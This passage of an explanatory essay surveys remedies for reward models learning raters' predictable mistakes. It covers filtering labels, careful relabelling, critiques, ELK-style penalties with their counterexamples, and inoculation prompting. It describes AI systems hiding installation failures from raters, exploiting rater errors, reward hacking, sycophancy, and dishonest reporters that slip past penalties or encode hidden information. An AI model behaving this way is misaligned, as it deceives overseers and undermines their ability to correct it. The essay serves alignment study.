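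The equation describes average behaviour, but real training learns from a limited sample of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, a few chance successes at cheating early in training sometimes led to a cheating strategy, even from a starting point that looked safe in the average calculation. Varied training could also shorten the delay, since in *Physics of RL* a habit of thinking about reward spreads from task to task. The early lessons Tyre describes could plausibly survive a short run in which raters' mistakes are rare. Wentworth's reply becomes more convincing the longer the run and the more often exploiting those mistakes is rewarded.

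## Can the labels or the training be changed so that errors stop counting?

The simplest remedy is to keep bad labels out of the training data. Christiano suggested having the model write two answers to each question and keeping the comparison only if people are confident that one is better. Training then penalises the intended function only when people confidently rate the better answer as worse. This remedy targets the argument's third premise, that raters' predictable mistakes end up in the data.

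Suppose a developer tries this in the tax example. Raters discard half of the ordinary comparisons as too close to call, but they discard 90% of the tax questions because they know they don't understand tax. That leaves 49,000 ordinary comparisons and 200 tax questions. The intended function's total disadvantage falls from 2,400 bits to 240, and a head start of 1,000 bits lasts for about 205,000 of the retained comparisons, up from 42,000. But if raters are as confident about tax as about everything else, they discard half of each kind, and tax questions still make up 2% of the data.

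Confidence is an imperfect guide to accuracy. In the driving study, the demonstration that people had watched influenced even their most confident choices, so filtering by confidence would not have removed that influence.

Even if a filter removed every wrong label, a model that gives the intended answers and one that predicts the raters would fit the remaining labels equally well, as they would if the raters were omniscient. A bias towards short descriptions could still favour predicting the raters. Filtering also removes many of the hard questions, so the remaining labels contain little information about how the model should answer them.

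Diluting bad examples with good ones is no substitute for removing them, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of harmless chat and code with security flaws. Training on the flawed code alone makes the model misbehave in conversations unrelated to code (emergent misalignment). With the mixtures, fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the examples were flawed code. But after training on only 20% flawed code, 22% of answers were misaligned when the system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) asked for answers formatted as a Python string. The flawed code was deliberately bad, unlike raters' mistakes, but the results show that a model can learn a flaw that appears only in contexts like those of the bad examples.

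### A second, more careful label

Christiano also proposed using the mistakes that people can catch. In a simple labelling process, one person answers a question. In a more careful process, people gather camera footage, many people's answers and help from AI systems before giving their best answer. The developer trains on questions that the simple process got right, plus perhaps a tenth as many where the careful process corrected a mistake. A model that predicts the simple process gets the corrected cases wrong, while the intended function gets them right. Training then favours the intended function, because it favours whatever predicts the labels better (the fourth premise).

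The corrections have to outnumber the mistakes that remain. Suppose accountants relabel 500 of the 2,000 tax questions and choose the right answer 80% of the time. About 65% of the tax labels would still favour the wrong answer. For most labels to favour the right answer, the developer would have to relabel more than half of the questions or drop the unchecked ones.

A harder problem is that the model can also learn to predict the careful process, including the accountants' mistakes. In Christiano's invented figures, predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits, predicting the careful one takes 2,000, and answering honestly takes 10,000. Careful labels rule out the 1,000-bit option, but predicting the careful process still takes 8,000 fewer bits than answering honestly. He hoped that the careful process might become hard to predict if it involved AI systems as large as the model, since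 a model can't easily represent another of its own size.

### Critiques from AI assistants

An AI assistant could also help the original raters, for example by pointing out that the long answer to a tax question relies on a repealed rule. This narrows the gap between the information the model has and the information the raters use.

Critiques would only have to get most raters to choose correctly on every recognisable kind of question. If they lowered the rate of wrong choices on tax questions from 80% to 40%, for example, the labels would rank the right answer first. The intended function's extra loss would fall from 1.2 bits per question to 0.15, and it could remove the rest by being less confident. An average improvement could hide kinds of question where the critic misses the error or talks raters into a new one. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes,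 so a critic may be weakest at catching errors it shares with the assistant it is checking.

Christiano suggested asking the model in training to explain why a label is wrong, since a bad label favours predicting people only if the model can tell why it is wrong. People would then have to recognise the explanation as plausible, which is easier than finding the error themselves. The model might learn to invent explanations of how people had gone wrong. Christiano thought training would neither penalise nor favour plausible inventions, so something else could still bias the model towards honesty.

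The Alignment Research Center is less sure that assistance changes the basic problem. Its human simulator is meant to cover cases where AIs help people train further AIs, and so on, by predicting what people would conclude at the end of the chain. Such a simulator might be too slow or complicated to learn, or it might be right about everything, but showing either would take a new argument.

### Making honesty pay for itself

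Christiano's main proposal changes the learner, because with better labels alone, a model that predicts people's answers still has a shorter description than one that answers honestly. The proposal starts from the fact that an honest model describes language twice, once in its rules for translating knowledge into words and again in its model of the world, which includes people who know what those words mean. A model that predicts people's answers needs only the second description.

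Christiano proposes describing the translation rules first and using them to reduce the number of bits needed to describe people. The network has two outputs, one that answers honestly and one that predicts what a person would answer. Training first fixes both outputs and the part of the world model that doesn't concern human answers. It then fills in the model of people, accepting only versions whose predicted answers match the honest ones on a set of questions that people get right.

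With the same invented numbers, the two outputs take 11,000 bits on top of the world model. But only about one in $2^{10{,}000}$ possible models of people would happen to use language correctly, so the matching condition saves 10,000 bits. That leaves 1,000 bits, the same as for predicting people alone, so the honest output is tied with that alternative. The careful labels would then break the tie in its favour, since they rule out predicting the simple process, and predicting the careful one still takes 2,000 bits. Christiano called the assumptions behind this calculation "somewhat-heroic".

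*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, an essay that grew out of further work with Christiano, tests the idea as a contest between a defender, who proposes a way of setting the prior, and an attacker, who looks for a dishonest model that takes fewer bits to specify. Several attacks succeed because any condition that the two outputs can express can save bits, whether or not it concerns honesty. For example, a dishonest model could include the condition that its world model predicts one half of each training input from the other half. This saves so many bits in specifying the world model that honest translation can save few more.

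The defender can respond by requiring the outputs to match on all possible inputs, so that the condition no longer contains information about the training data. But people can't answer every question, so the condition has to exempt questions they wouldn't understand. A model of people who understand nothing meets this condition trivially, and a condition so easy to meet saves almost no bits. The essay names this problem after humans with rocks for brains and describes it as basically fatal to that version of the proposal.

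### Penalties on the human simulator

Developers could instead add a penalty that applies to the human simulator but not to the direct translator. This targets the fourth premise by making fit to the labels only part of what training rewards. The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for such ideas and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes to proposals that survived every counterexample it had listed, then described a new counterexample to each main family of proposals. The table includes those families and two weaker ones, using the earlier example of the vault and the diamond.

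| Training requirement or penalty | Why it might expose a human simulator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a perfect fake | It picks at random among situations that fit the footage, using the internal state as its source of randomness |
| Penalise reporters that other programs could adapt to predict people | The simulator contains a reusable model of human judgement | A scrambled simulator gives the same answers but is useless to other programs |
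| Reward answers that help a second AI with another task | True descriptions should be useful | The reporter passes on coded information through details people can't check, such as events on the far side of the moon |
| Penalise sudden changes of answer | If a thief blocks the camera faster on each attempt, the simulator's answer flips once the footage no longer shows it | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small internal change but a large change in the world |
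| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can use | The simulator needs the footage, while the translator may need only a few internal facts | Working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer internal facts than working out the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state until nobody can reconstruct the footage from it | The simulator loses the evidence that a person would see | The best compression may keep only what a person would believe, mistakes included |
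| Edit the predictor so that one answer changes, and check that the others still make sense | Edits made through a simulator might have implausible consequences | The reporter detects the edit and gives the answers a person would expect in the edited situation |
| Train reporters for gradually stronger predictors, penalising large changes between them | An honest reporter might need only small updates | The predictor develops a new way of representing the world, and simulating people is easier than learning to translate it |

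Several of the counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. The simulator can then include extra machinery that avoids the penalty and still be simpler and faster than the translator. If the two were close in complexity and speed, a modest penalty might be enough. The counterexamples show that no listed penalty works in every conceivable case, but they don't show how often training a real network would produce these workarounds. Today's reward models, which often match raters poorly, may be far from the worst case.

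### Telling the learner how raters err

Another approach leaves the errors in the data and adds a description of them to the formula that predicts the labels. If that description correctly captures when raters make errors, the intended function combined with it fits the labels as well as the rater function does, so the errors provide no evidence against the intended function.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula for how well a rater's choices should match their true preferences. To illustrate, one simple adjustment multiplies the score difference by a number $k$ between 0 and 1 that represents the rater's knowledge of the subject:

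$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Setting $k=1$ gives the ordinary formula. With $k=0$, the formula assigns a 50% chance to either label whatever the scores are, so the label doesn't change the scores. A developer who set $k$ to 0 on tax questions would stop the raters' mistakes on those questions from affecting the reward model. In the paper's test, with raters who were likely to give unreliable feedback, the adjusted reward models put more weight on features such as factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

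This version can discount a mistaken label but can't recover the right ranking from it. It also depends on someone estimating what raters know.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) goes further by modelling what raters believe when they see only part of what happened. It assumes that a rater imagines the situations that could have produced the evidence and judges their average value. If an AI maximises these judgements but does not behave in the best possible way, raters must overestimate its work more, or underestimate it less, than they would if it did. Making raters overestimate more can amount to deception. Making them underestimate less can waste effort, as when a child who is supposed to vacuum the house follows their parents from room to room so that the parents notice the work.

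Knowing the raters' beliefs can correct some of these errors. Suppose an assistant installs software and raters see only the log. The installation can succeed with a clean log (value $a$), fail with visible errors (value $b$), or fail with its errors hidden, which also produces a clean log (value $c$). Raters who see a clean log think there is a 90% chance of success, so they value it at $0.9a+0.1c$. If their choices show that they value it 1.8 points above a log with errors, an ordinary reward model trained on those choices would also score a hidden failure 1.8 points above a visible one.

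If the developer assumes that a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one, then $c=b$ and

$$0.9a+0.1b-b=0.9(a-b)=1.8$$

so success is worth 2 points more than either kind of failure, and hiding errors earns nothing. For this to work, the reward model has to see whether the installation failed, even though the raters can't.

Without the assumption that $c=b$, the same choices would also fit a world in which a hidden failure is as good as a success and both are worth 1.8 points more than a visible failure. Lang and colleagues assume instead that the value of a sequence of events is the sum of the values at each moment. They found cases where ordinary training goes wrong but this assumption, combined with a complete account of raters' beliefs, recovers the right values. They warn that some ambiguity usually remains, even with unlimited data.

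### Preferences and mistakes in the same label

A developer might hope to learn the raters' errors from the labels themselves, instead of having to assume them. Two lines of arithmetic show why this can't work without further assumptions. Raters in the tax example choose the long, wrong answer 80% of the time, so the log-odds in its favour are $\ln 4$. Suppose these log-odds are the sum of how much the raters really prefer the answer and how far a weakness for length misleads them:

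$$\ln 4=\underbrace{\ln 4}_{\text{preference}}+\underbrace{0}_{\text{mistake}}$$

$$\ln 4=\underbrace{-\ln 4}_{\text{preference}}+\underbrace{2\ln 4}_{\text{mistake}}$$

In the first explanation, raters want the long answer and choose it without error. In the second, they would prefer the short, correct answer, but their bias towards length outweighs that preference. Both explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more labels from the same raters can't show which is right.

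Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given the right assumptions about how the person turns preferences into choices. Someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves just like someone who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the absurd explanation adds little more than two minus signs, one on the preferences and one on how the person acts on them.

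Developers therefore have to make an assumption about what counts as a mistake. They might assume that raters want correct answers on tax questions because raters clearly want them on questions about capital cities. Or they might show raters the tax rules, ask them to choose again, and treat the second choice as the better one. The second choice is new evidence about the rater, but the developer decides to trust it over the first. Harsanyi's distinction between actual and informed preferences relies on the same kind of assumption. Most people would accept it for Ron's medicine but might dispute it for a moral question.

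### Asking for the flaw during training

With inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the flawed behaviour to the training prompts, then removes it when people use the model. During training, the model can fit the flawed examples by following the request, without acquiring the flaw as a general habit.

The tax example shows why this could work. The expected gradient of −0.6 came from the gap between the intended function's 20% and the raters' 80%. Suppose the developer states in the prompt that these raters favour long answers on tax questions, and the model already follows such instructions well enough to predict 80%. The expected gradient is then zero, and when the developer removes the instruction, the model goes back to 20%. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that the instruction makes the flawed examples less surprising, which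 reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In three other settings, training on narrow behaviour such as insecure code would normally have caused emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant almost completely prevented this.

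Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method under the same name, and one of their experiments used a bias much like a rater's. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews on data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores and all others had low ones, then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Describing the bias in the training prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to it. In general, the more strongly a prompt produced the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested.

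The method also reduced sycophancy in a maths task, though small changes in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Preliminary results suggested that the protection could weaken with longer training, which matters because the pressure from rater errors grows with the amount of data.

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned models only on fixed examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in training with automatically checked answers, reports a similar effect in two Qwen models, which exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time with the training prompt and almost never without it. Africa and Holmes report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) that Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

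### When the flaw comes back

Work in 2026 showed that inoculation often leaves the behaviour in the model, and a suitable prompt can bring it out again. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When asked for its name in the format of those examples, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" largely stopped this in nine of ten training runs. In those nine, restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the behaviour back at substantial rates.

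Even a harmless-looking prompt describing a "truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers after inoculation against the effects of insecure code. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts recover more of the suppressed behaviour when they put the network into an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness when developers inoculate at an earlier stage of training. Prompts that mentioned a quarantine, sandbox or simulation raised the misalignment rate from 21% to between 38% and 51% on questions like those used in training.

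Training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, can reduce the problem. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions, only the exact inoculation prompt brought back broad misalignment, in 11.6% of answers. When they used another model's answers, the rate was 21.6%, and similar prompts also brought it back. Qwen3-32B did not benefit from training on its own answers.

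Part of the measured effect may also come from the change of prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) showed that training with any fixed prompt, even an irrelevant one, can tie what the model learns to that prompt. Wanted behaviour can then disappear along with the unwanted when the prompt changes. Varying the prompt's wording restored more of the wanted behaviour but often brought back some of the flaw. A variant called stratified inoculation mixes in examples without the flaw. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), it leaked less of the unwanted behaviour than plain inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33.

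Africa and Holmes tried to make the trigger unavailable to users. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary, taught the model that it stood for the unwanted behaviour, used it as the inoculation prompt, and deleted it before deployment so that users couldn't type it. The table shows their results for a Qwen model, with the stratified method in the middle column.

| Measure | No inoculation | English prompt | Deleted token |
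|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking under ordinary prompts (score out of 100) | 78.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 |
| Misaligned answers after reward-hacking training, when a user types the English prompt | 30.4% | 14.7% | 1.6% |
| Agreement with a user's wrong answer under ordinary prompts | 29.8% | 17.7% | 27.4% |
| Agreement with a user's wrong answer, when a user types the English prompt | 73.2% | 50.3% | 61.5% |

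The token worked well against reward hacking but hardly at all against sycophancy, the flaw in the table that most resembles a rater bias. Africa and Holmes conclude that even on tasks where the token worked, it hides the behaviour rather than removing it. Using the models' weights, they found strange prompts that brought back much of the behaviour in two of three models.

### Describing the rater instead of the flaw

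Inoculation requires the developer to know the flaw well enough to describe it. This is easier than correcting every label, since a developer can know that raters overvalue length without knowing which long answers are wrong. But inoculation doesn't help with mistakes nobody has noticed, and these probably include many judgements that people would take back only after long reflection.

Harris and colleagues instead propose evaluation-conditioned training, which adds a note to each training prompt about how reliable its rater is, then describes a better rater when people use the model. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the rater's suggestibility, which the prompt stated. When the prompt described a rater who was not suggestible at all,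 a description not used in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without the notes.

Three of the nine runs did not improve. Some of the evaluators in training also already rewarded honesty more than agreement, so the model had examples of the direction in which to extrapolate. In a second experiment, a model trained on politically slanted articles was even-handed 49.8% of the time, and 64.8% of the time when the articles came with accurate notes about their slant. The original model, which had not been trained on the slanted articles, was even-handed 82% of the time.

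The Alignment Research Center considered a similar idea in its contest. Entrants proposed training a model on judgements of increasing quality, each marked with a number, then asking for a judgement at a number far beyond any in the data. The counterexample is a model that learns to predict what the data-collection process would record under each number. If the process would never normally produce the requested number, the most likely explanation might be a clerical error, and the model would predict whatever was recorded with that error. Asking for a perfectly informed rater's judgement carries the same risk, because no such rater labelled any of the data.
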